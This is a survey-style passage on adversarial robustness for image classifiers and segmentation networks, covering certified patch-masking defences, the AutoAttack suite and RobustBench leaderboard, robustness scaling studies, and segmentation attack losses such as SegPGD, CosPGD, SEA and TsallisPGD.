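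### Masking out a patch

An adversarial patch is a visible, printable pattern confined to one region of the scene, such as a sticker on a sign. The attacker can choose any colours, so small-norm certificates do not protect against it. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels can have an ℓ2 norm of almost 35, about 60 times the radius in the smoothing example. However, the patch leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so a defender can remove it completely by covering the right region.

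PatchCleanser, a defence that Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, uses this fact without having to know where the patch is. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to German road signs. For a patch of 5 × 5 pixels on a 32 × 32 image, it used 36 overlapping masks of 9 × 9 pixels, placed so that at least one mask covers any possible patch. The defence labels the image once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every other mask in turn. If the minority label stays the same under all of these second masks, the defence returns it. If no minority label does, it returns the majority label.

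The image has a certificate if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks. This is enough because one of the masks, m, covers the patch, so the label under m is correct and stays correct whichever second mask the defence adds. If the majority label is wrong, the defence therefore returns the correct label found under m. It cannot return a wrong minority label, because adding m as the second mask removes the patch and restores the correct label.

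On road signs this condition is hard to meet, since one mask can hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the defence certified 4.8% of 2,000 test images. Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, favouring masks near the centre:

| Classifier and training | No patch | Patch attack | Certified |
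|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 72.8% | 1.7% |
| Small network, masked signs | 93.2% | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50, masked signs | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

All these figures are for classifiers with the defence switched on. The comparison with ordinary training overstates the new method's advantage, because PatchCleanser already used classifiers trained on partly covered images.

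In the last row, the true robust accuracy on a single task lies between 60.0% and about 85.7%. The upper figure is probably much too high because the attack was not adaptive. Saxena and colleagues computed each patch against the undefended classifier, at one random position. An attack designed to defeat the masking could bring accuracy much closer to 60.0%, but it could not bring it below 60.0% on those images with a patch of that size.

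The certificate also starts from a clean image with a known label, while a deployed system may receive an image that already carries a patch. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence with certified recovery for such images. Patch sizes are still set by convention, as the ℓ∞ budgets are. *CertMask* (2025), another masking defence, uses squares covering 1% to 3% of an ImageNet photograph.

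Masking is harder to apply to segmentation, because the network also has to label the hidden pixels. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) uses an inpainting network to guess the hidden content from its surroundings, then segments the completed images. Its best recovery scheme makes five versions of the image, each showing a different set of vertical strips. A patch can touch at most two of the versions. If all five agree on a pixel's label, at least three still agree after any attack, so the majority label stays the same.

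They tested this on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes, using a transformer-based network called BEiT-B. For patches covering 0.5% of the image, an average of 46% of pixels were both correct and certified, but the defence lowered the mIoU without any attack from 53.1% to 24.9%. Certified detection, a weaker guarantee, leaves the network's output unchanged and ensures only an alert on any pixel whose label a patch has changed. For patches covering 1% of the image, this guarantee held for 64% of pixels, but the method raised false alerts on 20% of correctly labelled pixels in clean images.

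Large surfaces account for much of the certified area. Averaged over all classes, recovery certified only 13% of each class's pixels, compared with 41% for big classes such as road and sky. Yatsura and colleagues explain that a patch can cover a small object entirely, in which case no method could recover it. This limit is a problem for driving systems because distant pedestrians appear small in the image.

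### Whether the certified budgets matter

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security. Most certificates cover a small ℓp ball around the image, but a rotation or a slight camera shift can move an image far outside it. Gaussian smoothing certifies only ℓ2 balls, although *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later variants that cover other shapes. Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can read the certificates learns where adversarial images cannot lie and can search elsewhere, so they would show certificates only to trusted users.

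The objection about size is hard to answer for street scenes. On a 1,024 × 1,024 image, a certificate for an ℓ2 budget of 0.17 guarantees robustness to all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.024/255. The usual test budget of 8/255 is over 300 times larger, so the certificate gives an engineer almost no information about robustness at that budget.

Certified figures are the only ones that a later attack cannot lower, provided that the proof and its code are correct. Attacks cut thermometer encoding from 50% to 0% within months, but no attack can lower Cohen and colleagues' 49% at a radius of 0.5, apart from a small allowance for sampling error. A better proof can only raise it. But a guarantee is useful only if the certified set resembles a change that could happen. A sticker on a sign is a more realistic change than an ℓ2 ball, so the 60% for road signs is the more useful guarantee, although it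 covers only one square digital patch on 2.4% of the image.

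## 2020 to 2026: standard attack suites and leaderboards

Certificates for large networks cover ℓ∞ budgets far below 8/255, so researchers still have to attack classifiers to compare them at 8/255. An attack fitted by hand to one defence gives the most reliable result, but it takes an expert's time, and two experts may tune it differently. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that takes less expert time because it runs with the same settings on every classifier. Croce and Hein had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 evaluation advice sometimes overestimated robustness, often because their attacks used a poor step size or loss.

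### The four attacks

Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout. If the steps are too large, the attack jumps over the peaks of the loss, and if they are too small, it may never reach them. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to carry a colour value across its whole allowed range, and halves them when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and it halves the step size if either of these holds:

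- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last check, and the attack did not halve the step size then.

After halving its step size, APGD goes back to the best image it has found and searches more finely around it. Each step combines 75% of the new movement with 25% of the previous one, which steadies the direction. The evaluator chooses only the number of steps.

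APGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The gain was small, with average robust accuracy at 54.8% under the best fixed-step version and 54.0% under APGD. When Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with their own loss, average robust accuracy dropped to 48.5%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

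Their loss is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the stop sign with logits 4, 2 and 1, DLR is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.67. The perturbation that changed the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1 raises it to 0.25, and a positive value always means a wrong label. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, as defensive distillation roughly did, the numerator and denominator both grow a hundredfold, so DLR and its gradient stay the same. The Carlini–Wagner loss has the same numerator but no denominator, so it grows with the logits. The gradient of cross-entropy vanishes under the same scaling.

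A CIFAR-10 defence that trains a network by controlling its level sets shows how much the choice of attack loss can matter. The network's accuracy was 81.3% without an attack and 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy, which had little effect because nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. APGD with a targeted form of DLR reduced accuracy to 41.2%.

The targeted form pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class t:

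targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

AutoAttack's targeted APGD attack, which uses the targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10, this covers every wrong class. The loss requires at least four classes, so an evaluator can't use it on a classifier that only decides between "polyp" and "no polyp".

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the network as linear around the current image, which makes the boundary between the correct class and a target class flat, and moves to the nearest point on that boundary. For example, if the correct class leads by 2 logits and the absolute slopes of that lead add up to 100, the nearest point is 2/100 = 0.02 away under ℓ∞, or about 5/255. Real networks are not linear, so FAB repeats the calculation from the new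 point. The attack succeeds if the final distance is within the budget.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It recolours a randomly placed square of the image within the perturbation budget, reads the model's scores and keeps the change if the loss improved. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. Hiding a model's gradients does not stop this search, so Square Attack can find failures that AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks miss.

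AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if every run fails on it. To save time, it runs the attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The figures for four CIFAR-10 defences, at ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, show why the worst result for each image is the right one to keep:

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
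|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Level sets | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The model trained with bilateral adversarial training has an average accuracy of 47% across the four attacks, but its accuracy falls to 29.4% when the attacker can choose the right attack for each image. This is lower than its accuracy under any single attack because the attacks succeeded on partly different images. Against k-winners-take-all, whose loss has many discontinuities, FAB failed on every image and Square Attack reduced accuracy the most.

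### What the suite did to published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and measured lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The largest drop was on MNIST, from 64.3% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported result, which had required 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

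They also tested nine cases of randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients for each APGD step. Robust accuracy fell in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. One of these classifiers fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

Models trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues mostly lost only a few points under AutoAttack, and the most robust CIFAR-10 models all used variants of that method. The best MNIST model allows a rare check on AutoAttack itself, because its designers trained it for certification. Its robust accuracy was 96.38% in the original evaluation and 93.96% under AutoAttack, and its verified lower bound is 93.32%. AutoAttack's estimate is therefore at most 0.64 points above the true robust accuracy.

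### RobustBench

The RobustBench leaderboard, which opened in 2020, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The maintainers run the test themselves. A new entry needs a public paper and the model's weights, though one without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard lists the lower accuracy beside AutoAttack's.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier, because standard attacks tend to fail on them whether or not they are robust:

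- classifiers with gradients that are zero almost everywhere, such as those that round their inputs
- classifiers with any randomness in their output
- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every image they label

Most of the ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues broke would violate one of these rules. The rules also exclude randomised smoothing, which has a valid certificate but which AutoAttack cannot test reliably.

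For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, entries from the RobustBench leaderboard and the 2021 paper give this progression:

| Entry | Date | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | n/a | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| PGD training with unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Larger network and extra data | October 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Better data augmentation and extra data | March 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |

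Two groups raised the record to 70.7% and 71.1% in 2023, and a third reached 74% in 2024. The budget was the same in every case. Ten years after the discovery of adversarial images, the best of these networks still failed on about one in four small photographs.

ImageNet scores are lower, even at half the perturbation limit. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues tested ten published ImageNet models at a limit of 4/255. The best kept 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, and three others scored above 51%. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so it has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to rank the top four with confidence.

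Robust training still lowers accuracy on clean images. RobustBench lists robust models without showing what each architecture would score after ordinary training, and *VanillaBench* (2026) adds those baselines. It finds that the newest robust models come closer to the accuracy of ordinarily trained ones than early robust models did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

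Croce and colleagues also checked the collected models for side effects of robustness and found that robust classifiers are underconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points for the ℓ∞-robust models, compared with 4 for an ordinary one. A car that hands control to the driver whenever its classifier's confidence drops below a threshold would therefore do so too often. Rescaling the logits removes much of the gap, but not all. The robust models were also worse at detecting images unlike any in their training data, although they handled blur, noise and other common corruptions better.

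### Data, compute and a human ceiling

The network that reached 74% came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether the remaining errors would disappear with larger networks and more data. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of varying quality, which they measured with FID, a statistical distance between synthetic and real images. They then fitted a formula to the loss on test images:

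L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + FID)^ε

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, and ε here is an exponent, not the perturbation budget. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but the last term does not. Better synthetic images lower it only to E, its value when they match real images perfectly.

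A related fit estimates how best to divide compute between network size and dataset size. With good synthetic images, the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.56 and the best dataset size as compute to the power 0.43. With 100 times the compute, the network should therefore be about 13 times larger and the dataset about 7 times larger. With the worst images, the factors are about 29 and 3.5, because adding poor data helps less. Earlier record-holders were far from the best division. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training compute and 70% less inference compute, then used more than 10²¹ operations and 300 million synthetic images to reach 74%.

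Their formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited data. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times more than their best network needed. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024.

They also showed people the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that people would score only about 90% on AutoAttack images, because in about 10% of cases the perturbation had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. One perturbed horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the participants. This contradicts the assumption behind the 8/255 budget, that no change within it alters the correct label. If the estimate is right, a score of 74% is about 16 points below the best a person could achieve, rather than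 26.

The two estimates of 90% come from separate evidence, which makes them more believable, but neither is firm. The scaling estimate extrapolates a curve from one family of networks on one dataset over about nine orders of magnitude. The human estimate depends on a few participants looking at 32-pixel images, where a change of 8/255 can blur the only pixels that show a horse's legs. Other researchers have fooled people with small perturbations of larger ImageNet photographs, more easily when they computed the perturbations on a robust network, but they used a different norm. These results therefore don't establish a 90% ceiling for street scenes or medical scans. Evaluators still need to check attacked images by eye in those settings before counting them as errors.

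### Testing the attacks themselves

A leaderboard score is only as good as the attack behind it, and AutoAttack gives no indication of how far its result lies from the true worst case. AttackBench, a 2025 benchmark for attacks, offers a relative measure. It runs many minimum-distance attacks on the same model and keeps the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Sorting these distances gives the lowest known curve of accuracy against budget. An attack's optimality is

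optimality = (R − A_attack) / (R − A_best)

A_attack is the area under the attack's curve, and A_best is the area under the lowest known curve. R is the model's clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the lowest curve reaches zero. If the clean accuracy is 0.9 and that budget is 20/255, R is 18 in units of 1/255. If the attack's area is 7.2 and the best area is 6, the attack scores (18 − 7.2)/(18 − 6), or 90%. A score of 100% means only that the attack matched the best one in the pool.

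AttackBench scores each attack separately, while Scionis and colleagues combined attacks. They started with seven minimum-distance methods, including a version of APGD, and repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack raised the average optimality most per query (one forward or backward pass through the network). They chose the combinations using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

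At 12,000 queries, the new combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 10 of the 13 models under ℓ∞ and 12 of 13 under ℓ2. They did less well in a direct comparison at the usual leaderboard budgets. Under ℓ2, they reduced accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and by up to 4.8 points more on one ImageNet model. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack reduced accuracy by 0.2 points more on average. Across all 30 models, the new combinations never lowered AutoAttack's ℓ∞ figure by more than half a point. The leaderboard numbers for adversarially trained classifiers at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet have therefore held up well against newer gradient attacks.

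The choice of budget and norm is a bigger weakness. When Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. The model that ranked first under ℓ∞ kept 66.5% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 but only 7.8% at an ℓ1 budget of 12 (ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes). Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, which avoids choosing one budget but gives weight to budgets that may not matter in a particular application.

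They also suggest that evaluators save computation by rejecting a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, since further queries can only lower the new model's curve. This comparison is sound within the suite, but it doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, because a later attack could lower that model's curve too.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the path of an attack reveals more than its final result. He trained three versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, one normally and two with PGD examples at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. He then ran 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly labelled images per model and recorded the loss, the agreement between successive gradients and the first step at which the model mislabelled the image.

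The two adversarially trained versions had similar loss curves and gradient agreement, although their robust accuracies differed substantially. They differed more clearly in the number of steps before failure. This is partly by construction, since the share of images that never fail during the run is itself a measure of robust accuracy. Gomes had found that a spiky loss can expose gradient masking, and Durgule's result suggests that a smooth loss is of little use for judging how robust an unmasked network is. His evidence comes from one small architecture and simple images, so the experiment needs repeating on larger models.

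### Passing the suite without being robust

Tramèr and colleagues had warned that a defence can stop a fixed attack without being robust, and a leaderboard gives researchers a motive to build such a defence. A researcher who tunes a defence until its AutoAttack score rises may only be learning what AutoAttack misses. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, as it did for the k-winners-take-all defence. The defence's designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%, but Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.4% by running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. An adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of one version of the defence to almost zero.

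Croce and Hein present the suite as the minimum that any new defence should face, not as a final test. It has worked as a minimum, since it would have corrected nearly all the evaluations they examined. After the k-winners-take-all case, Croce and colleagues added an automatic warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. They also invite adaptive attacks on any entry.

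The leaderboard's main safeguard is to exclude certain types of defence, so its results are reliable only for the types it allows. Stronger tests lowered AutoAttack's figures by at most 0.06 points for the top three entries of 2021, all of which were adversarially trained. This precision does not extend to defences that break the rules, such as those that clean each image with a random process before classifying it. The 2026 attack combinations do not fill this gap, because they use only gradient attacks and omit the gradient-free search that had exposed weaknesses in the k-winners-take-all defence. An engineer can reject a classifier that fails AutoAttack within the relevant perturbation budget, but one that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed specifically for it. Segmentation networks need a different suite, such as SEA.

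## 2022 to 2026: segmentation defences re-tested with stronger attacks

In 2021, Xu and colleagues' DDC-AT networks kept at least 40% of their clean mIoU under six steps of BIM at the training budget. That attack maximised cross-entropy averaged over all pixels, a loss that segmentation researchers had adopted from image classification. From 2022 onwards, several groups designed losses for segmentation, ran their attacks for hundreds of steps and reduced the same networks' mIoU to near zero.

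### Why cross-entropy is a poor attack loss

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to pixels that the attack has already flipped. With two classes, a pixel's contribution to the gradient scales with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This factor is 0.99 for a flipped pixel with p = 0.01 and 0.1 for a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9.

This can send the attack in the wrong direction. For example, a colour value may affect both pixels, so that raising it lowers the correct class's lead over the other class by one unit at the flipped pixel and raises it by one unit at the correct pixel. Raising the value increases the loss by 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, so PGD raises it. The flipped pixel becomes more wrong, which gains the attacker nothing, and the correct pixel becomes harder to flip. If the attacker multiplies each pixel's contribution by p, the change in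 loss becomes 0.0099 − 0.09, or about −0.08. PGD then lowers the colour value, which pushes the correct pixel towards an error. Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, rescaling the whole loss has no effect, but changing the balance between pixels can reverse the attack's direction.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, observed this imbalance in a real attack on an adversarially trained PSPNet. They split the loss into a part from correctly labelled pixels and a part from mislabelled ones, and found that the mislabelled pixels accounted for most of the total. Because the loss can rise without more pixels being mislabelled, they measured the attack's progress by the share of mislabelled pixels. PGD with cross-entropy can still flip the remaining pixels, because their small contributions add up over many steps, but an evaluator who stops early will overestimate robustness.

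### SegPGD and CosPGD

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, gives the two groups of pixels different weights:

L = ((1 − λ)/N) Σ_correct L_i + (λ/N) Σ_wrong L_i, with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

N is the number of pixels, L_i is the cross-entropy of pixel i, and t is the current step out of T. At the first step λ is 0, so only correctly classified pixels count. Halfway through, λ is about 0.25 and a correct pixel has three times the weight of a wrong one. By the end the weights are almost equal. Keeping λ at 0 throughout works less well, because the attack then ignores wrong pixels, which can return to their correct labels as the perturbation changes.

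Gu and colleagues then ran 100 attack steps against adversarially trained networks from earlier work, whereas Xu and colleagues had mainly reported results for six. The mIoU of a PSPNet on Cityscapes fell to nearly zero. Gu and colleagues also used SegPGD to train new networks, with half of each batch clean and half attacked. They reported that a PSPNet trained this way kept 17.0% mIoU on PASCAL VOC after 100 steps of SegPGD at 8/255.

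SegPGD treats a pixel that is barely wrong and one that is hopelessly wrong alike. *CosPGD* (2023) replaced the two groups with a weight that changes smoothly for each pixel:

w = σ(z_y) / ‖σ(z)‖₂

Here z holds the pixel's logits, z_y is the correct class's logit and σ is the sigmoid function. The attack multiplies the pixel's cross-entropy by the weight, which is the cosine of the angle between the squashed logits and a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For a pixel with logits 4, 2 and 1, the first belonging to the correct class, the weight is 0.65. If the attack changes the logits to −3, 4 and 1, the weight drops to 0.04, and the pixel has little further influence. The method also applies to other tasks in which a network predicts a value for every pixel, and an attacker without the true labels can use it in a targeted form.

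### ALMAProx

SegPGD and CosPGD try to mislabel as many pixels as possible within a fixed limit on perturbation size. ALMAProx, which Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed presented at the CVPR conference in 2023, instead looks for the smallest perturbation, measured in the ℓ∞ norm, that mislabels 99% of pixels. It turns the 99% requirement into penalty terms in the objective, then alternates between reducing the penalties and shrinking the perturbation.

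Croce and colleagues compared ALMAProx with a fixed-budget attack on 160 PASCAL VOC images. They counted an image as robust if the attack could not mislabel 99% of its pixels within a given budget. The two attacks performed similarly on an ordinary network. On an adversarially trained one, ALMAProx left 77% of the images robust at a budget of 32/255 after 500 steps, while the fixed-budget attack left none after 300. ALMAProx is therefore useful for showing that a weak network fails under tiny changes, but it can badly overestimate the robustness of a stronger one.

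### SEA and its bound on mIoU

The fixed-budget attack in that comparison is part of the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which is used to test segmentation models much as AutoAttack is used to test classifiers. SEA attacks every image three times, with a different loss each time, and keeps the worst result.

One loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between the network's probabilities and the true label. Unlike cross-entropy, it has a maximum, ln 2 per pixel, and its gradient vanishes as p approaches 0. A pixel's contribution through the correct class's logit has the strength

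½ · p(1 − p) · ln((1 + p)/p)

This gives 0.023 at p = 0.01 and 0.034 at p = 0.9, so the correct pixel now counts for more. The same property would be a serious flaw in an attack on a classifier, because the attack has to change a single answer that is often very confident.

The second loss, masked cross-entropy, drops every mislabelled pixel from the gradient, much as DAG did in 2017. Those pixels can then return to their correct labels, as Gu and colleagues had warned. Croce and colleagues suggest that this matters most at small budgets, where many flipped pixels stay close to the decision boundary. Their results on a robust network fit that explanation. At 4/255, the Jensen–Shannon loss did slightly more damage, leaving 88.7% pixel accuracy compared with 89.2% for masked cross-entropy. At 12/255, masked cross-entropy did more, leaving 31.5% compared with 38.6% for the Jensen–Shannon loss.

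The third loss targets mIoU. An attacker cannot maximise the damage to class-wise mIoU directly, because its value depends on the pixel counts of all test images together, while the attack perturbs one image at a time. Croce and colleagues got around this with an upper bound. Leaving the false positives out of the denominator can only make a fraction larger, so for each class s

IoU_s = TP_s / (TP_s + FP_s + FN_s) ≤ TP_s / (TP_s + FN_s) = TP_s / N_s

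where N_s is the number of true pixels of the class. Averaging over K classes gives

mIoU ≤ (1/K) Σ_s TP_s / N_s

The right-hand side sums over correct pixels, giving each pixel of class s a fixed weight proportional to 1/N_s, so the attacker can lower it image by image. In the earlier example with 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, each pedestrian pixel weighs nine times as much as a road pixel. If the attack erases the pedestrian and keeps the road, the bound is 0.5 and the actual mIoU is 0.45. SEA's third loss is masked cross-entropy with these weights, calculated from training-set pixel counts so that the attack uses no information from the test set. Of the five single attacks Croce and colleagues compared, the one using this loss produced the lowest mIoU in 15 of 18 tests.

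All three runs use APGD, the attack from AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, for 300 steps. Croce and colleagues noticed that it sometimes got stuck regardless of the loss, although larger perturbation budgets eventually reduced accuracy to zero. They therefore start with a budget of 2ε for 90 steps, reduce it to 1.5ε for the next 90 and use ε for the last 120. This worked better than 300 steps at a constant budget or three restarts of 100 steps.

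To find the worst result for pixel accuracy, the evaluator keeps the most damaging attack on each image. Class-wise mIoU is calculated from totals across all images, so switching the attack on one image affects the whole score. SEA therefore starts with the attack that gives the lowest mIoU overall, then goes through the images in random order and switches attacks wherever that lowers the mIoU. It stops when no switch helps, usually after 5 to 10 rounds.

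Croce and colleagues compared SEA with their own versions of the two earlier attacks on PASCAL VOC. PIR-AT is a robust network that they trained themselves. The figures are pixel accuracies:

| Network | Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ordinary training | 1/255 | 17.2% | 12.9% | 4.9% |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | 2/255 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| UPerNet, PIR-AT | 8/255 | 77.8% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
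| UPerNet, PIR-AT | 12/255 | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% |

The DDC-AT network labels 92.8% of pixels correctly without an attack, but only 0.2% under SEA at 2/255, a quarter of the perturbation size that Xu and colleagues trained it to resist. Earlier tests with SegPGD and CosPGD had already shown that it was very weak. The choice of attack made the largest difference for PIR-AT at 12/255, where accuracy was 17 points lower under SEA than under SegPGD. SEA includes no gradient-free attack, so it may overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks its gradients. Croce and colleagues left a black-box attack for segmentation to future work.

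### TsallisPGD

In May 2026, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, proposed a loss with an adjustable balance between pixels. It uses the Tsallis cross-entropy, which has a parameter q:

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

The gradient of this loss is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by p^(1−q). As q approaches 1, the factor approaches 1 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 0 the factor is p, as in the two-pixel example. With two classes, a pixel contributes most when

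p = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

This is 0.75 for q = −2 and 0.5 for q = 0. The attacker can therefore choose which pixels to concentrate on. The strengths for the two pixels in the earlier example are:

| Loss | Wrong pixel, p = 0.01 | Correct pixel, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, halfway through | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.10 |
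| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.0099 | 0.09 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.000001 | 0.073 |

Matyasko and colleagues tested fixed values of q and found that no single value was best in every setting. On PIR-AT at 12/255, for example, q = 1 left 52.4% pixel accuracy and q = −1 left 31.5%, but at 4/255 the best value was 0.5. TsallisPGD therefore raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. It first focuses on pixels that the network labels correctly and confidently, and ends with ordinary cross-entropy. The researchers chose this range from six candidates on separate validation images and used it unchanged for every network.

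TsallisPGD was compared with five other losses in 21 tests on seven networks, all with SEA's optimiser and 300 steps. It was best or joint best in 16 tests for pixel accuracy and 13 for mIoU. Many margins were small. On PIR-AT at 8/255, for example, accuracy fell to 72.8% under TsallisPGD, 73.0% under SegPGD and 73.1% under CosPGD.

Using the same optimiser for each loss shows that much of SEA's lead over CosPGD came from the optimiser. Croce and colleagues had run CosPGD with fixed-step PGD, which left PIR-AT with 56.6% accuracy at 12/255. With APGD and the shrinking budget, the CosPGD loss left 34.6%. The loss also mattered, because ordinary cross-entropy with the better optimiser still left 53.1%.

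TsallisPGD does not replace SEA, since its single run left PIR-AT with 72.8% accuracy and 39.0% mIoU at 8/255, while SEA's three runs left 71.7% and 34.6%. The comparison also omitted SEA's class-weighted loss, which alone had reduced mIoU on that network to 38.4%. When Matyasko and colleagues combined runs with several fixed values of q, accuracy fell to 71.2%, slightly below SEA's figure, but mIoU was 36.3%, still above SEA's. Since 2023, stronger losses have lowered the accuracy estimate for PIR-AT at 8/255 by only about half a point, which makes it one of the better-tested results for a segmentation network.

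### Ten attacks on 22 networks

Halmosi and colleagues suspected that most segmentation networks published as robust were not robust at all, because they performed almost as well on clean images as ordinary networks. Robust classifiers nearly always lose some clean accuracy. At ECCV 2024 they presented tests of 22 adversarially trained networks on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, using ten attacks at 8/255 and keeping the worst result for each image.

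Four of the attacks came from an earlier version of SEA. Two more were new and used Adam, a common optimiser for training networks, in place of PGD's fixed steps. The rest were ALMAProx, DAG with two different step sizes, and PDPGD, which also looks for a minimal perturbation. DAG, ALMAProx and PDPGD do not limit perturbations to a fixed budget, so Halmosi and colleagues scaled any that exceeded 8/255 back to that size.

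A DeepLabv3 network trained with DDC-AT had an image-wise mIoU on Cityscapes of 49.63% without an attack, 45.29% under the weakest of the ten attacks and 0.02% under all ten together. An evaluator who used only the weakest attack would have concluded that the network was almost unaffected. The paper's main table attributes the 45.29% to DAG with the smaller step size, but its supplement lists the same number under PDPGD.

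No single attack was best on every network, and the combination was often much stronger than its strongest member. For each of the PSPNets on Cityscapes, the combined results were:

| Training | Attacked images per batch | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Class-wise mIoU, clean | Class-wise mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 93.1% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 0.0% |
| DDC-AT | half | 92.8% | 0.01% | 63.9% | 0.01% |
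| PGD | half | 92.5% | 0.03% | 61.9% | 0.04% |
| SegPGD | half | 91.8% | 0.01% | 59.7% | 0.01% |
| PGD | all | 83.8% | 51.5% | 32.7% | 16.4% |
| SegPGD | all | 83.3% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 20.3% |

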